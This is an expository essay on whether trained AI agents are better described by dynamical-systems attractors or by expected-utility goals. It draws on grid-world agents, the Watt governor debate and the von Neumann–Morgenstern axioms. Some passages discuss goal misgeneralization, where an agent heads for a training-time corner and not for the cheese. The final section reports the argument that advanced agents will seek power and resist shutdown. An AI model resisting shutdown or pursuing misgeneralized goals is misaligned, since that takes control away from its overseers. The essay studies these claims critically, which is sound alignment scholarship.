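# Dynamical Systems and Expected Utility as Descriptions of Goals in Trained AI

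## What it means to describe a system by its dynamics or by its goals

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and afterwards it can behave as if it had a purpose that no programmer wrote into it. Researchers predict such behavior in two main ways. A utility description assigns the network beliefs and a utility function, and predicts that it will act to maximize that function, exactly or nearly. A dynamical description treats the network, often together with its surroundings, as a dynamical system, which is a set of states with a rule for how the state changes over time. It predicts behavior from where the state settles, how fast it gets there and what dislodges it. Utility descriptions come from economics and decision theory, and dynamical descriptions come from physics and control engineering. Cognitive scientists have argued over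 much the same choice, often using the Watt governor, a steam-engine regulator, as an example.

Both descriptions are easy to try on the small agents that Dash (2026) trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*. An agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid, one square at a time. Each episode sets a start square and a goal square, and the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal square. From this experience, a small network learns to estimate how valuable each square is for reaching a given goal square. After training, Dash turned off random exploration, so the agent always steps to the neighboring square with the highest estimate.

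One of these agents reaches a particular exit near the middle of the grid from every starting square. Both "it wants the exit" and "its state flows to the exit from most starting points" predict this, where the state is the square the agent occupies. If we move the exit one square diagonally and run the same network again, the agent gets trapped in another part of the grid from most starting squares. The description "it wants whichever exit it receives" wrongly predicts that the agent would reach the new exit.

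At each step, the agent moves to the neighbor with the highest learned estimate, so it always maximizes that estimate one step ahead. But because the estimates have false peaks, it often fails to maximize its chance of reaching the exit. A description of the agent as a utility maximizer therefore needs to specify which utility it maximizes.

### The vocabulary of dynamics

A state is everything one needs to know about a system now in order to apply its rule, and the path the state takes over time is a trajectory. The rule comes in two usual forms, which Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, set side by side: an equation for the rate of change, when time runs continuously, and a map from each state to the next, when time moves in steps. The grid agent follows a map, with one arrow leading out of each square. For the other terms a single equation is enough:

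dx/dt = rx − x³

The state is one number, x. The left side of the equation is the speed at which x changes, and r is a control parameter, which stays fixed while x changes. A fixed point is a state where the speed is zero. Since rx − x³ = x(r − x²), the speed is zero at x = 0 and, if r is positive, also at x = √r and x = −√r.

A state is stable if the system tends to return to it after a small disturbance. Near 0 the cubic term is tiny, so the speed is roughly rx. If r is negative, a small x returns to 0 from either side. If r is positive, x moves away from 0. At r = 0 only −x³ remains, which still moves x back toward 0, but more and more slowly. So 0 is stable when r is zero or negative and unstable when r is positive. At the two outer fixed points, the slope of the right-hand side, r − 3x², is −2r, which is negative, so small displacements shrink and both points are stable.

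With r = 4 the fixed points are −2, 0 and 2. At x = 0.1 the rate of change is about 0.4, so x rises; at x = 3 it is 12 − 27 = −15, so x falls. Every positive start ends at 2, and every negative start ends at −2. The states 2 and −2 are attractors, which means that nearby states move toward them and stay near. The basin of attraction of 2 is the set of all starting states that end up there, which here is all the positive numbers. A state resting at 2 returns there if a disturbance moves it to 0.5, but ends at −2 if the disturbance moves it to −0.5, even though the rule hasn't changed. Stability concerns only small disturbances; how large a disturbance the system can recover from depends on the basin.

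When r is −1, every trajectory ends at 0. If r then rises slowly past zero, the point 0 loses its stability and two new attractors split off from it. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as a control parameter varies. Just past the bifurcation, the new attractors are close to the old one (at r = 0.01 they are at 0.1 and −0.1), so the state changes little at first, even though a disturbance too small to notice has already determined which side it takes.

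An attractor can also be a cycle, a set of states that the system visits over and over. On the grid, some failures are cycles and others are single squares where the agent keeps walking into a wall. Dash examined 7,760 pairings of a trained agent with an exit, across all his settings. The exit's basin covered at least three quarters of the squares in only 17 percent of the pairings. In 54 percent, another attractor's basin covered at least half the grid and more squares than the exit's basin did.

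The usual picture of stability is a ball, which is stable at the bottom of a bowl and unstable on top of a hill. Quan (2026) uses this picture in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* before distinguishing stability from optimality as an aim for learning systems, though under suitable conditions a stable control strategy is also the optimal one by some measure. The worked equation describes a ball in thick syrup. For r at or below zero, the ball rolls in a bowl, and for positive r, the bowl has a hump in the middle with a valley on either side.

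Nobody thinks the ball has a goal, though, so an attractor is at most a candidate for a goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of self-maintaining patterns in the artificial-life simulation Lenia, discusses this problem and leaves open whether the geometry of basins alone could give a general measure of goal-directedness, the degree to which behavior is organized toward an outcome.

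### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average of the values assigned to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors to an exit. The short corridor gets it there early if a door is open, but the agent fails if the door is shut. The long corridor always gets it there late. If arriving early has a utility of 10, arriving late 7 and failing 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the door is open, then the short corridor has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the long one has 7. We therefore predict that the agent will take the short corridor.

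If the belief is lowered to 0.6 and the utilities stay the same, the short corridor scores only 6 and the prediction changes to the long corridor. The prediction also changes to the long corridor if the belief stays at 0.8 but the utility of a late arrival rises to 9. Predicting even a single step therefore requires both the utility function, which gives the relative worth of each outcome, and the belief, which gives how likely each action is to bring each outcome about.

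Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the same point with a delivery drone. A drone that has a perfectly friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the destination will set the pizza down in traffic. Levine writes the theory for whole courses of events: the agent has a model of how the world responds to its actions, and it picks the policy, or rule for acting, whose predicted futures have the highest average utility. (A classical theorem derives this kind of maximization from axioms about preference.)

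Expected utility treats beliefs and utilities separately, and as Levine notes, the same behavior is generally consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. An observer who sees the agent take the long corridor can't tell whether it doubts that the door will open or has a utility function that barely penalizes being late. Anyone who infers a utility function from behavior must therefore assume something about the agent's beliefs.

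### Where a trained network has dynamics

The phrase "the dynamics of a neural network" can refer to three different things, and an attractor in one need not correspond to anything in the others.

During training, the state is the full list of weights, millions or billions of numbers that change with each step. The usual rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss (a measure of error on the training data) falls fastest. Each step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares this motion to a marble sliding downhill under heavy friction. For an imaginary network with a single weight x and the loss x⁴/4 − rx²/2, gradient descent with very small steps follows the worked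 equation above.

Larger steps can make training diverge from a minimum that smaller steps would reach. On a bowl-shaped loss λx²/2 with step size η, each step multiplies the weight x by 1 − ηλ. The weight converges to the minimum if ηλ is between 0 and 2, but above 2 it overshoots further with every step. Real training also uses a random batch of data for each step and varies the step size on a schedule, so the update rule keeps changing.

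An attractor of training is a setting of the weights, not a state of the world that the finished network brings about. Training may well lower the loss, but that doesn't tell us whether the network will drive any quantity down or up once training stops.

Activations are the values a network computes on its way from input to output. A recurrent network carries some of them over from one moment to the next, so its state changes even when its weights are fixed. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and simple video games and treated each agent's memory and environment as one joint state. Once an agent had adapted to a task, the joint state settled into a closed loop that repeated episode after episode. When the researchers disturbed either the agent's memory or its surroundings, the loop soon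 re-formed. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew.

The joint state matters here because Dash's grid agent has no memory. Its loop runs entirely through the world, from position to action to new position.

Training can also reshape the dynamics of the activations. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), a recurrent network that learns to choose between two options starts with no visible structure in its state space and ends with two stable fixed points, one for each choice. Training has roughly the same effect there as raising r in the worked equation.

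Nearly all language models are transformers, and their loop lies outside the forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. In a forward pass, the text goes once through a stack of layers (between 6 and about 100, by Farid's count), and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule differs at every step, and the steps run out before anything can be said to settle. Jaca and colleagues study movement through the layers but keep it separate from movement across generated tokens.

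*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how a model generates text in a loop. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The forward computation is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the choice of token.

A text that grows by one token at every step never returns to an earlier state, so it has no literal fixed point. But if the model sees only a window of fixed length, the number of possible windows is finite, and a model that picks its tokens deterministically must eventually repeat a window and then cycle forever, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves. The same argument is informative for a deterministic system whose state is its position on a grid of 64 squares, because it must repeat a position within 64 steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and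 a window of 1,000, however, the number of possible windows has about 4,700 digits, so the guarantee is almost useless for predicting any run that anyone will observe.

Researchers therefore look for attractors in a summary of the text. The summary may be the last few tokens, where a repeated phrase appears as a cycle even though the full text keeps growing. Or it may be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) turned each reply in a conversation between models into an embedding of 384 numbers. They call the regions where conversations end up "attractor-like", by analogy.

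The case is a little clearer when each output replaces the previous text, because then a text can recur. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) found that a model settles into a stable region of meaning when told to paraphrase its own last output, but keeps wandering when told to negate it. Tacheny notes that the embedding is only a measurement and that the state is the text. The same caution applies to the whole approach, because a conversation can settle on a topic while its wording keeps changing, so whether it counts as settled depends on which summary the observer picked.

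### What would favor one description over the other

The better description is the one that predicts behavior in new conditions with fewer assumptions, because a description with enough free parameters can fit any behavior already observed.

A thermostat shows how to count the assumptions each description needs. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. Describing the thermostat as wanting the room to be 20 degrees now gives the wrong prediction. A defender of that description could add that the thermostat believes it is attached to a heater and can never learn otherwise, which corrects the prediction but adds two assumptions. The dynamical description needs only the new wiring, which reverses the sign of the feedback and makes the set temperature unstable instead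 of stable.

Some researchers also define goal-directedness in terms of prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, quote a definition by MacDermott and colleagues on which a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its choices well. They object that such a score measures the fit between a formal model and a system rather than an objective property of the system. In a maze without cheese, for instance, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same. The objection matters little when comparing descriptions, because the comparison is meant to measure how well each description fits the system in new conditions.

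The case for describing a system by its goals is stronger for trained networks than for thermostats. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes agents trained to find cheese that always lay in the top-right corner of a maze. In training, "it wants the cheese", "it wants the corner" and "its position flows to the corner" all predict the same paths. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

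Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a related network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 corner region, and it sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would reach with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting the cheese. One could describe this result as two goals whose strength depends on distance, or as two attractors whose basins depend on where the cheese lies.

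A further experiment by Mini and colleagues gives some support to describing the agent by its goals. They raised a single activation out of 32,768 inside the network, and the agent often walked to the corresponding spot in the maze, though it was harder to steer to some spots. A system is called retargetable if a small change can give it a different target while leaving its competence intact. Thinking of the target as stored separately from the skill of reaching it gives a researcher a reason to look for such an activation, which a map of arrows showing the agent's movements does not.

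On Dash's grid, the description "It wants whichever exit it receives" covers all 64 exits in one sentence, but in the average run of his main setting it is wrong for more than half of the pairs of start and exit. The full maps are always right, but Dash had to trace every arrow to make them, and each new exit needs a new map. He also tried an intermediate test that uses only the arrows on the squares next to the exit, four at most. If none of these arrows points to the exit, no start can succeed. If half or fewer do, the test predicts failure, meaning that under a quarter of starts will reach the exit. In the main setting, 92 percent of the exits predicted to fail did so, and the test identified 93 percent of all the exits that failed.

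## Computation or dynamics: the dispute in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists had an argument about people that resembles the choice between describing a grid agent by its goal and mapping its arrows. For some forty years, most of them took the mind to be a kind of digital computer that stores symbols and transforms them step by step according to rules. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder became a leading defender of the alternative view that minds are dynamical systems. The computational view he opposed differs from expected utility because it specifies a system's internal steps, while a utility description leaves open how the system arrives at its choice. But much of what the two sides worked out about dynamics, representation and explanation also applies to trained networks.

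### Two ways to govern a steam engine

Van Gelder's 1995 argument starts with a steam engine that drives machinery through a flywheel. The flywheel should turn at a constant speed although the workload and the boiler pressure keep changing, so the engine needs a governor, a device that adjusts the steam valve. A programmer would probably split the governor's task into steps. The governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve, and turns it. Then it repeats these steps. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the six parts that van Gelder thought such a device would need: a speed gauge, a pressure gauge, a unit that calculates the speed discrepancy, another that calculates the valve adjustment,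 a valve adjuster, and an executive that runs the others in order.

James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, is much simpler. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

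The equation for the arms gives the acceleration of their angle θ, measured from the vertical:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine and n is the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The other constants are the acceleration due to gravity (g), the length of the arms (l) and the friction at the hinges (r). The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the inward effect of gravity, and the third slows the arms whichever way they move.

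Suppose the arms are 0.4 meters long, so that g/l is about 24.5, and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, a little over one full turn per second. The arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel, which happens when cos θ = (g/l)/(nω)² = 24.5/49 = 0.5, at an angle of 60 degrees. At 8 radians per second, the angle is about 67.5 degrees. Below about 5 radians per second, the two terms can't cancel at any raised angle, and the arms hang straight down.

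This calculation treats ω as a control parameter, as if the arms were disconnected from the valve and the engine ran at a fixed speed. When the arms are connected, the engine has its own equation, in which ω is the changing state and the valve setting, which depends on θ, is the parameter. Wheeler compares the two systems in a table to show that each one's parameter depends on the other's state, a relation dynamicists call coupling.

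The arms and the engine are coupled, so we can't work out the behavior of one before the other. The arms' motion depends on the engine's speed, which depends on how the arms move the valve. The arms are still rising while the valve is closing and the engine is slowing, so there is no moment at which measuring ends and acting begins, and the device needs no executive to order its operations. A pair of equations replaces the list of steps, and the governor works if the pair has a stable fixed point at a suitable speed. Friction matters for stability because without it the arms would swing around their resting angle forever, even on an engine running at a fixed speed.

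The list of steps doesn't guarantee stability either. If the step-by-step governor changes the speed by more than twice the error it measured, the engine's speed will swing more widely with each correction, just as gradient descent diverges when its steps are too large.

Van Gelder drew three lessons from the comparison. First, very different kinds of system can do the same task. Second, a system may therefore do a task without symbols or calculation, even if the task seems to call for them. Third, cognition may be dynamical too, since people, like governors, must keep adjusting to surroundings that change while they act. The first two lessons are sound. The third is an analogy, and its strength depends on how much thinking resembles governing an engine.

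### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

The argument requires that Watt's governor work without representations, which are internal states that stand in for something else. If it has them, it may just be a computational device of an unusual design. Van Gelder gave four reasons for thinking it has none, and Bechtel answers each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder's first reason was that people who explain the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that their explanations rely on one anyway. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use to move the valve. Van Gelder also pointed out that a correlation between two things doesn't make one of them a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, but thinks that a representation also needs a user, which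 in this case is the valve.

Van Gelder's third reason was that the correlation isn't reliable. The angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, which is when the engine needs governing. Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he imagines a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms, and argues that its alarms still represent radiation leaks. The reason van Gelder considered deepest was that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment. He thought the notion of representation was too simple to describe this relation. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a quantity that it also affects.

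Bechtel's replies seem right, but they don't show that the governor uses symbols or works in discrete steps. The representation he identifies is a single number, the angle of the arms, and no rules operate on it. Calling the angle a representation does help with some predictions. If someone fits a spring that holds the arms down, the engine will run too fast, and a short way to work that out is to think of the valve as getting too low a reading of the speed. The maze experiment, in which raising one activation often sent the agent to the corresponding spot, can be interpreted similarly, with the rest of the network using that activation as information about where to go.

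Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, grants that Watt's governor has no representations but objects to van Gelder's use of the word "computation". Van Gelder applied it only to the manipulation of symbols by rules. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom he cited for the computational view, treated symbol systems as one kind of computer. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, who model the brain with neural networks, counted as a computer any physical device whose states cause transitions to other states. By their definition, evidence that the mind is not a symbol system doesn't count against its being a computer. But their definition is so broad that it also includes the governor and a ball rolling through syrup.

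Eliasmith also thinks the governor can't be for dynamics what the Turing machine (an idealized computer with an endless tape) is for computation, which is the role van Gelder gave it. The Turing machine is a mathematical object, and some other machines have been proved equivalent to it, but there is no theorem for deciding whether a brain is similar to a 
governor in the ways that matter. At most the governor illustrates ideas that, as Eliasmith points out, neural network researchers had already accepted. He adds that van Gelder elsewhere allows attractors or trajectories in dynamical models to be representations. If they can be, it is hard to see why the angle of the governor's arms can't.

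### The nature hypothesis and the knowledge hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder restated his position as two claims. The nature hypothesis is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning that every kind of cognitive performance is the behavior of some dynamical system in the agent, or in the agent together with its surroundings. The knowledge hypothesis is that we can and should understand cognition dynamically, by modeling it with equations and studying the models' attractors and bifurcations.

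Either claim could be true without the other. A brain might be a dynamical system that is too complicated for anyone to understand in those terms. Gregory Mulhauser, one of more than twenty commentators who replied in the same journal issue, gave an example of the reverse. A Macintosh that shows balls bouncing across its screen contains only digital code, yet the best predictor of where the balls will go is probably a dynamical model of elastic collisions.

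Under the broad definition, every computer is a dynamical system, which makes the nature hypothesis trivial. Van Gelder therefore used a narrower definition, calling a system dynamical if there are distances between its states and its behavior depends systematically on those distances. The governor's arms accelerate in nearly the same way at 60 degrees as at 61, and quite differently at 80. Two symbols on a Turing machine's tape are either the same or different, with no degrees of distance between them. The machine's time has no distances either, because the numbers that index its steps only put them in order. Van Gelder remarked that names from the New York telephone directory would do just as well.

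He also required the system to be at the highest level relevant to explaining the performance. A Macintosh working out someone's taxes is full of continuously varying voltages, but they merely implement a digital computer, and we explain the tax calculation at the level of the digital computer.

The psychologists Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn showed that a Turing machine, the standard example of a computer, can meet this definition of a dynamical system. They proposed to measure the distance between two of the machine's states by the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other. The machine then always moves to a neighboring state, so its behavior depends on distance. Van Gelder responded by adding the requirement that the distance can be specified without first knowing how the system behaves.

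Whether a language model counts as dynamical under the amended definition can depend on how its states are described. Two sets of activations have an obvious distance between them, but the distance between two passages of text depends on the choice of embedding. In any case, van Gelder meant the nature hypothesis to cover only evolved, biological agents, and took no position on artificial ones.

Randall Beer, a computer scientist who studies small simulated agents and was sympathetic to van Gelder's aims, doubted that the distinction could be made. He argued that both formalisms are so broad that no empirical fact settles which kind of system an agent is. When a state jumps around erratically, for example, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the system is chaotic or is following rules about symbols. Van Gelder compared this to a good forgery, which we may be unable to tell from a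 genuine banknote even though only the genuine one came from the mint. This is a fair answer about which kind of system an agent is, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do. Beer thought the debate was really about which point of view gives more insight with fewer assumptions.

### Two fingers and one equation

Van Gelder illustrated the knowledge hypothesis with decision field theory, a model of how people choose, and with Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz's model of how people move two fingers at once. The second model shows what a dynamical description can do at its best.

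At slow speeds people can comfortably wag their index fingers in two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers move inward together and then outward together. In the antiphase pattern, both move left and then both move right. When Kelso had people start in antiphase and gradually speed up, they switched abruptly to the in-phase pattern. People who started in-phase did not switch.

The model has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In-phase movement is φ = 0, and antiphase movement is φ = π, or half a cycle:

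dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The control parameters a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so both patterns are fixed points at every speed. A fixed point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side, −a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ, is negative there. At φ = 0 the slope is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so the in-phase pattern is always stable. At φ = π the slope is a − 4b, which is negative only while b/a is greater than 1/4. Once the ratio falls below 1/4, even a small disturbance moves the fingers out of antiphase.

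When a and b are both 1, the slope at antiphase is −3, and a small deviation shrinks to about 5 percent of its size in one unit of time. If a stays at 1 and b falls to 0.3, the slope is only −0.2, and 82 percent of the deviation remains after the same time. At b = 0.2, the deviation grows.

The basin of attraction shrinks as well. Its edges are two unstable fixed points where cos φ = −a/4b. At b = 1 they lie about 76 degrees to either side of antiphase, and at b = 0.3 about 34 degrees. At b = 0.25 they meet at antiphase and the basin disappears. Unlike in dx/dt = rx − x³, no new attractor appears nearby, so the fingers move all the way to the in-phase pattern.

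The equation was designed to produce the switch, so it gets little credit for that. But it also implies that just before the switch the antiphase pattern should get shakier, and that people should take longer to return to it after a nudge. Kelso and his colleagues went on to find both effects. It further implies that someone who has switched and then slows down will stay in-phase, because that pattern never lost its stability, and people do. (Van Gelder reports that antiphase also becomes possible again only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it collapsed. The basic equation doesn't reproduce this, since it has the same threshold in both directions.)

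A utility description could account for the switch by assuming that people's preference for the in-phase pattern grows with speed. But that assumption probably would not have led anyone to look for the shakiness before the switch.

### Whether an equation that predicts also explains

The finger model contains no muscles and no nerves, and some philosophers deny that it explains anything. Bechtel describes two kinds of explanation. In a covering-law explanation, we derive the thing to be explained from a general law and the particular circumstances, as when we derive the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume. In a mechanistic explanation, we identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they produce the behavior together. Bechtel thinks that some dynamical models fit the covering-law pattern, that most cognitive scientists look for mechanisms, and that the two kinds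 of explanation complement each other.

In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter standard, under which a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism and its equations to causal relations among them. By this standard, the finger model describes the behavior compactly but does not explain it. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had argued in 2008 that a dynamical model does explain a system if it predicts what would happen under other conditions. They added that it may be the best explanation available when the parts interact so closely that none has a separate function. Van Gelder had made a similar point using astronomy, arguing that nobody thinks the equations for the motion of the planets merely describe that motion.

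Both equations in this section are dynamical, but they differ by Kaplan and Craver's standard. Every symbol in the governor's equation corresponds to something an engineer can change. Doubling the length of the arms halves g/l, so the arms reach 60 degrees at a spindle speed of about 5 radians per second instead of 7, and the engine runs more slowly. Feedback does not prevent us from taking a system apart, either. Bechtel's example is fermentation, which textbooks draw as a chain of reactions even though some products loop back and regulate earlier steps. Biochemists still identified the individual reactions and the enzymes responsible for them.

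In the finger model, a and b don't correspond to any known part of the body. We can't use the model to predict what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibers that connect the two halves of the brain, and it assumes, without explaining why, that b/a falls as speed increases. But Richard Schmidt and colleagues found the same kind of switch between two people who each swung a leg while watching the other. An account of how one person's nervous system links the two hands wouldn't have predicted that.

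So each kind of model predicts the effects of different changes, and that matters more than which one counts as an explanation. An equation like the finger model may be enough to predict when a system will switch from one behavior to another, but preventing the switch by altering a part requires knowing what the parts do.

### Which disagreements survive Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels. At the computational level we ask what problem the system solves and why. At the algorithmic level we ask what representations and what procedure it uses, and at the implementational level we ask how the procedure works physically. (Marr's name for the top level is unlucky here, since nothing at that level requires symbols or steps.)

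The two governors solve the same problem of keeping the flywheel at a constant speed. They use different procedures and would usually be made of different materials, although a digital chip could simulate Watt's arms and drive the valve accordingly.

Some of the dispute disappears once we specify the level. Watt's governor computes something in the sense that it produces a valve setting for each engine speed, and Wheeler reports that van Gelder never meant to deny this. Van Gelder denied that the governor produces the setting by manipulating representations, which is a claim about the algorithmic level. Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman, also writing in the 1998 issue, thought that dynamics describes the substrate and computation describes the thinking that arises from it. If they are right, both descriptions can be true, as they are of the Macintosh doing someone's taxes.

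The disagreement between Bechtel and van Gelder about representation is unresolved. It is at least partly factual, because we can change an internal state and test whether the rest of the system uses it as information about something else.

Researchers also still disagree about whether we can study the upper levels without knowing about the lower ones. Steven Quartz, another commentator, thought this was the real difference between the two camps. Computationalists thought that an account of what a system's states mean could stand by itself, and dynamicists denied it. Quartz observed that we don't need to know about a computer's dynamics to explain how it calculates taxes, but we may need to know about them to explain why it crashes.

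Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps give an example based on a network by Jordan Pollack that checks whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. The network's state starts at 1, halves with each a and doubles with each b, and the network accepts the string if the state ends at 1. At the algorithmic level, this is a way of counting that should work for strings of any length. But if the hardware can't distinguish states less than 0.01 apart, the network begins to make mistakes at about six or seven a's, because the state is 1/64 after six and 1/128 after seven, a difference of less than 0.008. Someone who knows only the algorithm has no reason to expect these mistakes, but someone who has the dynamical description can predict roughly where they start.

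The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a problem for anyone who would drop the upper levels altogether. A trained acrobat and a drunk who stumbles down the road bumping into things are both dynamical systems. Dennett argued that to explain why one is doing well and the other badly, we need the idea of information, and with it the difference between getting the world right and getting it wrong. The grid agents raise the same problem. The square where an agent keeps walking into a wall is as much an attractor as the exit is, and we have to know the task to call one a failure and the other a success. A utility description starts from what counts as success, which places it near Marr's top level. It competes with a dynamical description only where the two predict different behavior.

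### What carries over to trained networks

A trained network is both a computer and, in the broad sense, a dynamical system. We can't infer from either fact whether it will pursue the same outcome when conditions change, because both are true of networks that will and networks that won't. We need to test the knowledge hypothesis instead, one system at a time.

Van Gelder wrote that the dynamical hypothesis would turn out to be false if cognitive scientists had given up dynamical models in practice after a long period of investigation. David Noelle worried that each side could meanwhile divide cognition into whatever "kinds of performance" suited its models. A test on a trained network can be quicker. It can also be stricter, because researchers can choose the behavior and the new conditions before either side makes its prediction.

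In the 1998 issue, Herbert Jaeger warned that the dynamical side may find this hard. The mathematics of attractors and bifurcations works best for systems with few variables, a fixed rule and little outside input. Animals have many variables, their input changes as fast as they do, and their rules change as they grow and learn. Jaeger thought that for such "wild systems" the notion of an attractor is no longer much help. A language model in conversation has at least the first two of these properties, and it has the third if its training continues.

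Haken, Kelso and Bunz could leave billions of neurons out of their model because relative phase happens to follow a simple law of its own. A dynamical description of a trained network also needs a variable that follows its own simple law, and such a variable may not exist.

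## Expected utility as a description of a trained system

A utility description has a requirement of its own: the system's choices must fit together well enough for one utility function to summarize them. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly what that takes. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. There are four axioms:

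- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

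Suppose an agent would rather reach an exit early than late, and late rather than not at all. Independence requires it to also prefer a coin flip between arriving early and never arriving over one between arriving late and never arriving. Continuity means that never arriving can't be infinitely bad, so the agent must prefer trying to arrive early over a guaranteed late arrival if the risk of never arriving is small enough.

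Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. As Levine notes, the function is unique except that we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant.

The agent with the two corridors has utilities of 10 for arriving early, 7 for arriving late and 0 for failing. It is therefore indifferent between arriving late for certain and a 70 percent chance of arriving early with a 30 percent chance of failing. An observer could find the 7 by varying these chances until the agent no longer preferred either option, and could then use it to predict choices they had never seen. For example, an even chance of arriving early or late is worth 8.5, and a 90 percent chance of arriving early with a 10 percent chance of failing is worth 9, so the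 agent should choose the second over the first.

### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The theorem does not establish whether any trained system satisfies the axioms. The usual reason for expecting capable systems to satisfy them is that others can exploit a system that doesn't.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $1 each time. After three trades the agent has A again and $7, and after nine trades it has A and $1.

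An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump, at least if refusing an offer ends the trading. When it holds C, it can foresee that if it accepts B, it will then buy A back and end up with A and $7. It prefers to keep C, so it stops there, having paid $1 for something it likes better than A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a higher standard for pumps. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what it would face. Gustafsson gives a more elaborate pump of this kind for each axiom.

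Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument that people in AI safety have built on pumps like these:

1. An agent that we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way it cares about.)
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
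3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such agents will seek power and resources and will resist being shut down.

Levine gives two reasons to expect something like the conclusion. Competition tends to eliminate agents that pay to end up back where they started. Reinforcement learning scores agents with a numerical reward, which already encodes an objective, though Levine warns that an agent trained this way often doesn't adopt the reward as its own utility function. However, selection can remove only the inconsistencies that hurt performance during training.

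Thornley rejects the first premise because none of the theorems people cite for it implies it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" theorems involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

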